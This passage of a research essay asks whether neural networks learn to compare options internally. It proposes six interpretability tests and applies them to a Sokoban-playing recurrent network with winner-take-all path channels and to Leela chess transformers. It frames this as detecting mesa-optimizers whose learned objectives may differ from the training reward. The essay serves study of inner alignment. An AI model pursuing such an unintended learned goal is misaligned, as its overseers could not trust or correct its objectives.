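Hubinger and colleagues discuss systems of this kind as hard-coded optimization, where designers write the search procedure and the learned part provides only the objective. They suggest that a strong outside search reduces the benefit of a network learning its own, which may make unintended internal search less likely. They also suggest that this design lets designers train the objective directly. If a network is trained only to predict reward, training favours accurate predictions even where a wrong prediction would produce good behaviour.

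The selection rule is the part of the system that people understand best. They can read it, test it separately and change it without retraining anything, as Ruoss and colleagues did when they corrected the values of moves that would repeat a position. An operator could forbid certain actions, or require a human's approval when the top two scores are close. If training had spread the comparison over thousands of weights, there would be no line of code to edit. A DDPG actor also has no selection step to change.

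The scores, unlike the argmax, are learned and can become less accurate outside the training distribution. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a learned objective is still underdetermined there, which they illustrate with their mazes with red doors. In a harmless example from chess, Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter player on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The argmax worked exactly as before, but the estimates it was maximizing were much worse. Taking a maximum can add to the problem by favouring overrated options, the bias that Double DQN was designed to reduce.

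Scores can also go wrong because the network was trained for a slightly different target. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. It solved 96.8% of them, more than any other version, but lost about 260 Elo points in full games. It chose moves the same way as the other versions, so inspecting the selection rule would not have revealed the problem.

Even when the selection rule is known, the scores may be wrong, and the network that computes them may contain a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that if an ordinary DQN could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to carry out something like a tree search internally. The action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues comes close to that case, although it is not a DQN, since it learned from Stockfish's estimates instead of from its own games. Ruoss and colleagues varied the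 number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, reasoning that a deeper network could carry out more steps of a search. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell slightly with thirty-two. These results fit a network that needs several steps in sequence, but those steps could be either a search or the recognition of complicated patterns.

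## What internal evidence would go beyond the built-in parts

A network could compare its options before its last layer, and neither its outputs nor a diagram of its architecture would show this. Researchers would have to look for the comparison among the activations. The five-part definition of comparison indicates what they should find there, and six tests follow from it:

1. The network has scores for at least two options, including one it rejects, in a place that the architecture does not reserve for them.
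2. Putting one option's score in place of another's has the effect that a common scale predicts.
3. Changing one option's score changes the internal signal for another option.
4. Removing this interaction leaves rival options active together or changes the choice.
5. Later layers use the result before the network produces its output.
6. The mechanism is absent before training and recurs in separate training runs.

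Each of these results can also have a more ordinary cause, so the case is only strong if a network passes the tests together.

### Scores for options that the agent rejects

To look for scores, researchers first need good estimates of each option's true value, for example from playing out each action many times. They then run the network in many states and train a separate probe for each option, which for the drone means flying on, hovering and recharging. The result is positive if the probes recover all three values from the middle of the network, even in states where the drone flies on. The test needs the rejected actions' values because a network that has already chosen an action may keep only that action's value. If the probes recover only that value, the result is negative.

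Using a linear probe to find action values is a very weak test near the output of a Q-network. The last layer computes each action's value as a linear function of the activations just before it, so the architecture guarantees that a linear probe can read the values there. Success is more informative several layers earlier, or in a policy network, where no layer has to contain estimates of reward.

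A probe that predicts a value from the activations may have computed that value itself. If the activations contain a drone's position and battery level, a probe could work out from them how much recharging is worth, even if the network never did. A small linear probe is less able to do this than a large probe. Training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network shows how much of its success requires no learned score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information an observer can decode from information a network uses. It cites language models that encode linguistic properties they do not need for their task.

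Several scores can also seem to be present when one variable affects them all. If a fuller battery makes all three actions more valuable, three probes that each read the battery level will all look accurate. So the probes should predict how the actions' values differ within a state, not just which states are good.

A signal that rises with an action's value may instead represent the probability of choosing that action. Neuroscientists disagree about this in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons that encoded only the probability of a choice, and a standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. In reply, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reported action-value signals that survived stricter tests, although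 the same groups of neurons also carried signals for policy and state value. In an artificial network, researchers can compare two states where every action is worth 5 more in one than in the other. A signal for action value should be 5 higher in the better state, while a signal for choice probability should be the same in both.

### Swapping scores

An interchange intervention copies part of the activations from one run of a network, the donor, into another run, the recipient. The rest of the network then continues from the altered activations. Suppose a probe has found a direction v, of length 1, along which the activations h carry an option's score. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns how models explain their own answers, pairs two edits that would suit this case:

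erase: h − (h·v)v

replace: h + (h′·v − h·v)v

Here h′ is the donor's activations. With h = (6, 3), h′ = (10, 8) and v = (1, 0), erasing gives (0, 3) and replacing gives (10, 3). Neither edit has an adjustable strength, so researchers cannot keep increasing it until they see an effect.

To test for a common scale, researchers replace one option's internal score with another's. Suppose a drone scores flying on at 10 and hovering at 6, and researchers change the hovering score to 10. If the scale is common, the drone should then have no preference. It should hover if the new score is 11 and fly on if it is 9. If the switch happens at some other value, the scores may be in different units, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the test is negative.

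Swapping a model's internal representations provides weak evidence if it only changes the behaviour, because almost any large disturbance can do that. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MANIPSCOPE*, replaced internal representations in a robot policy with those from a run with a different instruction. They found that the predicted actions can change without the robot adopting the other instruction's goal.

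The location of the swap also matters. A swap right next to the output succeeds almost regardless of how the model works, because it replaces the finished answer. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested three versions of the language model GPT-2 on sentences that it had to complete with one of two names. Swapping the outputs of the attention heads that write the answer produced the predicted name at least 98.5% of the time in every version. Swapping an intermediate signal that feeds those heads succeeded 64.5% of the time in the unmodified model and 93.0% in a version retrained to concentrate the computation in fewer parts.

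Copying activations at the wrong layers is a useful control because it should fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) copied activations between examples with different answers. Copying in layers 0 to 2 never changed the output to the answer from the source example, while copying at the best layer did so 92–98% of the time in all but the smallest models.

### Telling rival explanations apart

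A swap is most informative when rival explanations predict different results for the chosen donors. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used such donors in three models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In each model, a large vision-language network passes information to a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the movements. This information could be the scene's layout, the requested object's identity or the location to reach for.

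Suppose an apple lies on the left, a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The arm reaches left. The table shows where the arm should reach after a swap, depending on what the swapped activations contain.

| Donor run | Layout | Requested object | Target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits exchanged, "banana" | Right | Right | Left |
| Fruits in place, "banana" | Left | Right | Right |
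| Fruits exchanged, "apple" | Right | Left | Right |

In the first donor run, the banana is on the left, so the target location is the same as in the recipient, but the layout and the object are different. Swapping everything the action expert receives at one connection, or at three neighbouring ones, moved the arm's path at most 2.2% of the way toward the other fruit. The other two donors had large effects, concentrated in a narrow band of layers. These results match the column for target location.

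The action expert might still receive the layout and the object separately and combine them. If so, swapping both at once would also leave the arm's target unchanged, because the two changes would cancel. The researchers therefore swapped only the activations for the image, for the noun or for the text as a whole. With the first donor, the shift was still at most 5%, compared with 42–88% for the other two in the same layers. Earlier in the network, the noun's activations did encode which object was requested. Copying the activations for "banana" from a scene with the banana on the left sent the arm to the banana on its right.

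The study used 13 pairs of objects, two locations and only the first moment of each episode. Its swaps show where a variable can be transferred, but the variable may also exist elsewhere. The swaps are also not evidence of comparison by value, since a robot can follow an instruction to take the apple without assigning a value to the banana.

The same method could distinguish an option's score from a signal that marks the winner. Suppose the recipient's scores are 4 for A and 6 for B, so B wins. In the donor, A has 5 and B has 2, so A wins. If the transplanted signal is A's score, B should still win, 6 to 5. If it marks the winner, the choice should switch to A. The predictions reverse if the donor has 8 for A and 9 for B. Transplanting A's score should then make A win, 8 to 6, while transplanting the winner signal should keep the choice at B.

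### Raising one option and watching the others

For the third test, researchers raise the internal signal for one option and measure the signals for the others. Suppose a policy network gives options A, B and C logits of 2, 1 and 0, and B then goes up to 3. The log-odds of A against C, which is the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by C's, equals the difference between their logits:

log(p_A / p_C) = z_A − z_C

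because the total by which the softmax divides is the same for both.

| Case | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Log-odds of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 2 |
| B rises, separate scores | 2, 3, 0 | 25.9%, 70.5%, 3.5% | 2 |
| B rises and suppresses A more than C | 1.4, 3, −0.1 | 16.2%, 80.2%, 3.6% | 1.5 |
| B rises and suppresses both equally | 1.5, 3, −0.5 | 17.8%, 79.8%, 2.4% | 2 |

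With separate scores, the softmax alone cuts A's probability by more than half, so a drop like this is not evidence of learned competition. The log-odds between A and C stays at 2. A change in the log-odds, as in the third case, means that something before the softmax made A or C depend on B. An interaction can also leave the log-odds unchanged, because equal suppression of A and C cancels out in the difference. Probabilities cannot reveal this suppression either, because those in the last row are exactly what separate logits of 2, 3.5 and 0 would give. Only the raw logits or earlier activations show that A and C went down.

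Huang and Liu (2026) encountered this kind of cancellation in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, when they studied how language models pick a number from a range. If an edit only made numbers that begin with 1 more likely, it would multiply the probabilities of 11 to 19 by the same factor, leaving their shares within that set unchanged. But in one of the studies they report, edits moved 6–17% of the probability within such sets, so the edits did more than make a first digit more likely.

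Probabilities also saturate, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns. If A's lead over its only rival grows from 5 to 8 logits, its probability only rises from 99.3% to 99.97%. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits can reveal parts of a model that push down a particular answer, which probabilities hide when the answer's probability is already close to zero. The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to be. In GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that edits at the last token of a sentence's subject had 4.33 times the effect of edits at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times the effect when measured by logit difference.

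Counting changed answers is even cruder, because it misses an edit that cuts A's lead from 3 to 0.3. A still wins, although the edit removed 90% of the lead. The preferred measure in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) is the fraction of the lead removed.

### What a change in the log-odds can mean

Researchers have measured such changes in decision models, which take a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem by the psychologist Duncan Luce. For a rule that ignores the order of the options and gives each a positive probability, the theorem implies that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged only if the rule is equivalent to a softmax over a separate score for each option.

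Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, added a third option and measured how much it shifted the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival. The typical shift was 0.01–0.03 for a model that scores each option separately, 0.20–0.56 for the commercial model Jev, and 0.70–1.10 for a language model with all the options in its prompt. Jev gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so the researchers repeated the measurements and subtracted this noise. Even an irrelevant option that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted Jev's log-odds by 0.20 or more.

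These shifts show that the odds depend on the list of options, but not that the model compares scores. For example, a new option can change the positions of the others in the prompt. The designers may also have built in connections between the options. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested an encoder in which each option's activations can attend to those of the others. The log-odds of the right answer against a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 with each doubling of the number of options, but an untrained network with the same connections could also show some dependence on the list.

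Changing the input causes a similar problem. A stronger headwind may lower the drone's score for flying on and raise its score for recharging even if the two scores are not connected. Researchers therefore have to edit one score directly while keeping the input fixed. They also need a control edit of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Huang and Liu raised and lowered a single neuron's activation in the language model Qwen3-4B and measured the log-odds of answering 17 instead of 23. The average change was 0.64 in the prompts they had used to select the neuron, compared with 0.06 for a matched control neuron.

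A direct edit to the signal for B can still affect A and C through a built-in interaction. Many transformers rescale all their activations together before the output, so increasing the signal for B shrinks the signals for A and C. If both shrink by a fifth, the log-odds between A and C falls from 2 to 1.6. The same would happen in an untrained network.

### Removing the interaction

If B's signal suppresses A's, researchers can delete the connections responsible, or hold them at a typical value, and run the network again. Suppose the drone's score of 10 for flying on inhibits the signal for hovering, cutting it from 6 to zero. Without the inhibition, both signals should stay active, at 10 and 6. The drone might still fly on if a later part picks the larger signal, or slow down without stopping if a later layer blends the movements that go with each active signal. Either result would support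 the proposed mechanism. If the signal for hovering stays at zero after the deletion, something else was suppressing it.

Deleting a part can exaggerate or hide what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, because the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits. Permanent damage to the same region caused only a passing deficit. In language models, later layers can partly compensate for deleted attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting in advance which quantities should change and which should not. For the drone, the best place to measure the hovering signal is immediately after the deleted part, before later layers can compensate.

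### Following the result to later layers

A network might compare its options but not use the result, as when the maximum in the corridor network reached only a value head. Or the scores might go straight to the output, where the program's argmax makes the first comparison. In the fifth test, researchers therefore change the result of the suspected comparison and check whether later layers respond. They then repeat the change while holding those layers at their original values. The effect on the choice should disappear if it went through those layers and remain if it did not depend on them.

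Huang and Liu ran an experiment of this kind. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and briefly raised one activation just before the answer, which changed it from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so only the model's internal state could carry the difference forward. They then made two replacements among the outputs of the attention heads. Each restored 17 and had a similar immediate effect on the output, but their final effects on the log-odds of 7 against 5 differed by 0.119. This difference fell to 0.0025 when they held part of the last two layers fixed, so the later layers had evidently treated the two replacements differently.

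Huang and Liu say that a successful edit identifies a control point but does not establish how the model normally makes its choice. Their experiment also does not show that the model compares scores, because the model could simply have learned to favour 17.

### Untrained copies and repeated training

The last test repeats the others on the network before training and on several networks trained from different random starting weights. Any interaction that comes from built-in parts, such as attention or rescaling, will also appear in the untrained network. The additional trained networks guard against coincidence. Researchers who search thousands of units long enough will probably find a pair that seems to compete, but a chance result is unlikely to recur across networks.

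The pattern of scores and their effects on each other should recur across training runs, but it need not involve the same units. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size while its parts change. If the pattern appears in only some runs, those networks may still compare their options, because training can reach the same performance in different ways.

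A success rate for swaps also needs a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, stresses that the rate depends on which inputs and which swaps the researchers sample. For a margin of ε with an error probability of δ, a simple guarantee requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent tests. A margin of 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps. This only holds if the researchers fix the number in advance and do not stop as soon as the result looks good.

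### Choosing well without interaction

One could object that the tests set the wrong standard, because a system can choose well without its options affecting each other, as in the race model of starlings' choices. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* contrasts such races with models in which growing evidence for one option suppresses the others in a winner-take-all mechanism. In a pure race, raising the signal for B does not change the signals for A and C, so the race fails the third test and has no interaction for the fourth test to remove.

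Good performance does not show which kind of system produced it. *Disentangling Decision Models* (Teodorescu and Usher, 2014) compared an independent race model with four models that include competition, and noted that most models of such decisions fit the existing data. In *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, a simple race model could match people's average speed and accuracy, but not how their changes of mind depended on the number of alternatives.

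Separate scoring can work well in language models too. Teng and colleagues trained two models to score each option without access to the others. The models reached 79.5% and 78.0% accuracy, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for versions that read the whole list. Adding a channel through which the options could interact did not help, and training left it nearly unused. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, it picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The results may differ because Teng and colleagues' training loss applied a softmax across the options, which pushes separate scores onto a common scale. Teng and colleagues concede that separate scoring fits less well when the answer depends on the other options, as with "none of the above".

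An agent can do even less and still choose sensibly. The drone might check its actions in a fixed order and take the first that scores above 8. If flying on came first and scored 10, the drone would never evaluate hovering or recharging, so it would also fail the first test.

The objection is right that a network that fails the tests may still be capable and have goals. At most, failing shows that the network does not compare its options in ways the tests can detect. A drone that takes the first good-enough action could pursue an unintended goal as persistently as one that compares all three actions.

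## A Sokoban network in which rival paths suppress each other

The most detailed evidence of learned comparison comes from a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network builds routes for the boxes and found weights through which rival routes suppress each other. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

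### The puzzle and the network

Each level is a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable. The player loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

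The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) named in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It is also convolutional, so it updates each square from that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. The DRC(3,3) version has three such layers and runs through them three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number per square. A final block takes these maps as input and feeds a policy head and a value head.

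Training used an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, with the state value as a baseline. Nobody gave the network the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure, and the architecture reserves no channel for moves or routes. Value Iteration Networks and TreeQN, by contrast, have a built-in maximum or tree. Those structures did not help much here. Guez and colleagues report that DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 56% for a Value Iteration Network and 57% for ATreeC, TreeQN's actor-critic relative.

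### Earlier signs of planning

Guez and colleagues argued from behaviour that the DRC plans. It handled new levels, learned from relatively little data, and solved more levels when it could process the first position several times before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and also found that extra processing helped. Six extra rounds raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Without them, the agent often walked in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time. The extra rounds removed about 75% of those early circles.

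In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC. Their probes could predict from each square's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They then built levels where a box could take a short or a long route, and edited the activations to favour the long one. The agent took the long route in 56% to 81% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with at most 32% for edits in random directions in activation space.

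This is good evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but much weaker evidence of comparison. The probes predict what the agent will do, not how good the rejected routes are. The edit weakened the short route and strengthened the long one at the same time, so we can't tell from it whether either route suppresses the other.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They changed their minds after examining individual channels and the weights between them.

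### How the network builds and prunes a route

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 of them as path channels. Twenty of these mark future pushes of boxes, ten mark future moves of the agent, and the rest combine several directions. If a box-down channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box down from there. A route that goes right twice and then down appears as two active squares in a box-right channel and one in a box-down channel. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square at different times.

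A route takes shape in several stages:

1. The first layers activate short segments next to boxes and targets.
2. Extension weights pass the activation on to the next square in the same direction. They work forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Weaker weights start a turn into another direction.
4. Signals from targets and obstacles stop the extension.
5. If a segment runs into a wall, the wall produces a negative activation. The extension weights carry this back along the segment and weaken it.

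In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight at a junction and hit a wall. The negative signal travelled back, the failed branch faded, and the other branch grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network tried to route the box through it.

They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative square. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative activations also have other uses in the short-term channels.

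This kind of pruning evaluates a route without comparing it with others, because a wall weakens a route whether or not an alternative exists.

### How one direction wins

The network compares the short-term channels for different directions at the same square. On average, the weights make each direction strengthen itself and subtract from the others. The result passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Taufeeque and colleagues say that this approximates an argmax.

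A simplified version with two directions shows why. Suppose that in each round

new down = sigmoid(4 × down − 4 × right)

and the same for right with the roles exchanged. The table starts with down slightly ahead and shows what happens with and without the subtracted term.

| Round | Down, right with suppression | Down, right without suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.86 |
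| 2 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The real network has more terms and different weights, but it behaves similarly. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, with similar strength. Within two moves, the slightly stronger one, which started downward, had shut off the other. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again, both routes stayed active.

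### The network on the six tests

The network contains signals for options that it later rejects, in channels that the architecture does not reserve for them. It is less clear that these signals are scores, because Taufeeque and colleagues did not check them against the true value of each route. The path channels predict the agent's later moves very accurately, so they may track how likely the agent is to make a push more than how good the push is. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when interpreting signals in the striatum.

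The evidence for a common scale is also incomplete because the researchers did not swap one direction's activation for another's. Judging by the weights, the choice probably would not switch exactly where the two activations are equal, since the box-down channel reinforces itself more than the box-right channel does and so wins ties. In the simplified version, if down's weight on itself were 5 instead of 4, down would win even if it started at 0.48 and right at 0.52. The scale is therefore only roughly common to the two directions.

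The best-supported part is that one direction's signal affects another's. The evidence includes the weights and an example from ordinary play. Sometimes the agent pushes one box right from a square and later pushes another box down from the same square. The long-term channel already contains the later push, but the short-term box-right signal keeps the short-term box-down signal low. After the push right, the inhibition ends and the box-down signal rises. The board also changes at that moment, so this example isolates the effect less cleanly than a direct edit of the network would.

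Deleting the interaction left both routes active, as predicted. However, this test used a single level built for the purpose, and the paper does not report a success rate for this deletion across many ordinary levels, although it does for pruning.

Later parts of the network clearly use the surviving route. The box channels pass it to channels for the agent's own moves, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Four further channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and another four spread it over the whole grid, where the final block reads it. Taufeeque and colleagues edited each group in 10,000 positions and counted how often the agent took a different move that they had chosen:

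| Edited channels | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

The first two figures say little about comparison, because those edits are so close to the output. The figure for box movement is more informative, since those channels contain the competing routes. (The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not restrict the test to such moments.)

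They also erased what each group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, while leaving its computation for the current move intact. Erasing this from the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

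The network learned this suppression during training. Early on, the weights between directions were close to zero and, if anything, had the opposite of the winner-take-all pattern. That pattern was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The sigmoid was present from the start, but it produces competition only when the weights make its input the difference between directions.

Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension weights. Taufeeque and colleagues report winner-take-all weights in these networks too, but say that only "most" networks show the characteristic pattern. They established this from the weights and did not repeat the deletion experiment.

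### Values or a race?

The main doubt is what the competing activations measure. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that they resemble action values, because each one belongs to a particular push from a particular square, targets contribute positive signals and obstacles negative ones, and the stronger activation usually wins. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function" in the slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

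According to the paper, path activations differ from true action values because they include no penalty for longer routes. A longer route would have a lower action value because every step gives a reward of −0.1 and training used a discount factor of 0.97. For example, in a level with one box, a reward of 11 for the final push, and routes of 7 and 13 pushes, the returns are about 8.5 and 6.5, ignoring the steps needed to walk around the box. In the network, short routes win because a path grows by only a few squares at a time, so the two ends of a short path usually meet sooner, and the finished path then suppresses the others.

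Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose badly. They set up a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, and set the network's starting activations so that each route was two squares short of complete. The network took the longer route, which had reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network took the shorter one. A comparison of expected returns should have favoured the shorter route both times.

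This looks a lot like the race model of starlings' choices, except that the routes in the Sokoban network affect each other, and the one that is ahead can hold back the others. The result also depends on more than timing, because strength decided the case where both routes needed the same number of squares.

There is also a case for calling the activations evaluative. In Sokoban, whether a route is blocked matters far more than how long it is. In the example above, the six extra pushes lose about 2 points, but a box that never arrives loses the whole reward for finishing. The negative signals from walls track whether a route is blocked, and timing accounts for most of the effect of length.

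The claim that path activations do not capture length "at all" may be slightly too strong. On grids much larger than those used in training, the activations fade as a path grows beyond 10 to 15 squares. The fading seems to reflect a limit on how far the signal can travel more than discounting. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve some mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares that it had previously failed to solve.

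Other choices are harder to describe as a comparison of value. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan wins, regardless of which is best. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this.

The network therefore seems to have learned to compare the strengths of rival routes rather than their expected returns. This meets the five-part definition of comparison, in which a score can be as simple as an apartment's rent, if we accept a slightly biased common scale. It does not show that the network computes an action value for each push.

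### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Members of the group called the network a mesa-optimizer before they had found this mechanism. Their 2024 post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, applied the label because the network benefited from extra thinking time. A reader replied that Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to search internally, and that the extra time might only allow more elaborate processing of the current position, as in a deeper network.

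The path channels answer much of that objection. The network generates partial routes, extends them, drops those that fail and selects among those that remain. In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They treat the missing length penalty as a harmless case of a learned objective differing from the training reward.

The search part of this claim is convincing, at least for a loose definition of search. Whether the network has an objective is more doubtful, because Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent its objective explicitly. In this network, the preference for targets comes from weights that start paths there, and the preference for short routes comes from the speed at which paths grow. The network has no separate part that scores finished plans and could be replaced to give it another goal. If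 an objective can be spread over the whole mechanism, it's hard to distinguish an optimizer from a good procedure for one kind of problem.

An earlier project at the same organisation, FAR AI, ran into the same issue. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends* describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The paper calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that its range of goals is too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network solves a much harder puzzle, but its goals appear nearly as narrow.

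The wording of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* has become more careful in places. The original title included the term "value function", but the published title and abstract do not, and they describe the algorithm as "planning-like". The paper's discussion still makes both of the stronger claims.

### What the value head adds

The network also has a value head, which plays no part in the competition. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it mostly counts the active squares in the path channels. This would work because the number of squares left to cross roughly matches the number of steps left, which determines most of the remaining penalty.

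In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the value head's output. A probe that received only each channel's average over the grid explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance, depending on the layer. These averages reflect how much of the grid is active, but not where a route goes. Probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes picked up the values of different plans.

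If the conjecture is right, the routes compete in the trunk and the value head only summarizes what is left. Suppose two rival routes each occupy five squares. The head would count ten squares while both are active and five after one has suppressed the other. It would count five whichever route remained, and also in a network that had only ever considered one route. Deleting the weights between directions would test the conjecture. The count should then stay near ten, and the head should output a lower value because a higher count indicates a longer solution.

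The same group also trained a ResNet, a network without recurrence, with the same two heads. It solves 59.4% of the medium-difficulty levels, and probes detected plans in its activations as well. But Taufeeque and colleagues have traced the mechanism only in the DRC, and the ResNet's value head does not show whether rival routes also suppress each other in that network.

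## Candidate moves and answers inside chess and language models

The Sokoban network is small enough that researchers could inspect all of its channels by hand. In larger networks it is much harder to tell whether signals for rival options affect each other. The transformers of Leela Chess Zero are a good place to look because they treat each of the board's 64 squares as one position in a sequence. A move connects two squares, so researchers know roughly where to find information about it.

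### Tracing the features behind a move

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, took apart a Leela network with 15 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The researchers approximated both parts with 16,384 features apiece, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". To find the features behind a candidate move, they did the following:

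1. They removed one feature's contribution and ran the rest of the network.
2. They recorded how much the probability of the move changed.
3. They repeated this for the other active features and kept the most influential ones.
4. They removed each of these again and measured the effect on the kept features in later layers.

The result is a "pathway" for each move. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. A feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook is inactive on h7. When the researchers copied the feature's activation from a neighbouring square to h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The move's score evidently depends partly on whether an enemy rook defends h7.

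Lin and colleagues then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features. In confident positions, where the top move led by at least 80 percentage points, it was 1.63%, or about three shared features. It was 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features picked at random would have an overlap of 0.17%.

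The pathways also had little effect on each other. In confident positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, compared with 1.8% for features in the rival move's pathway.

This is what one would expect if the network scored moves in parallel. Its policy head computes each move's logit from the activations on two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it goes to. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features gather on these two squares layer by layer, and that by the last layer the features there account for nearly all of the effect on the move. The network could therefore score each move separately and compare them only in the softmax. It would then resemble a much larger version of a Q-network's last layer.

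### What the averages could hide

The 1.8% average does not rule out competition, because the paper's formula averages signed effects, so opposite effects can cancel. For example, removing one feature of the first move might raise a rival feature by 60%, because the removed feature had been suppressing it, while removing another might lower the rival feature by 60%. These two strong effects would average to zero.

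The average could also hide a few strong connections among many weak ones. Two lists of 100 features form 10,000 pairs. If 100 of these pairs had an effect of 50% and the rest had none, the average would be 0.5%. The suppression between box routes in the Sokoban network runs through particular sets of weights, and a similar mechanism in Leela might barely raise the average.

The overlap has a different problem, because the features were selected by their effect on softmax probabilities. Take a position with only two moves, each with a logit of 2. If a feature adds 1 to both logits, removing it leaves both moves at 50%, so it appears on neither move's list although the network uses it for both. If a feature adds 1 to the first move's logit only, removing it lowers that move to 26.9% and raises the other to 73.1%. A ranking that ignored the sign of the change would put this feature on both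 lists, and in a two-move position the lists would be identical. Lin and colleagues found so little overlap that their ranking presumably favoured features that raise a move's probability. With such a ranking, the softmax itself helps to keep the overlap small. A feature that lowered the rival move's logit would also look like one that raised the first move's logit. Ranking features by their effect on raw logits would avoid these problems.

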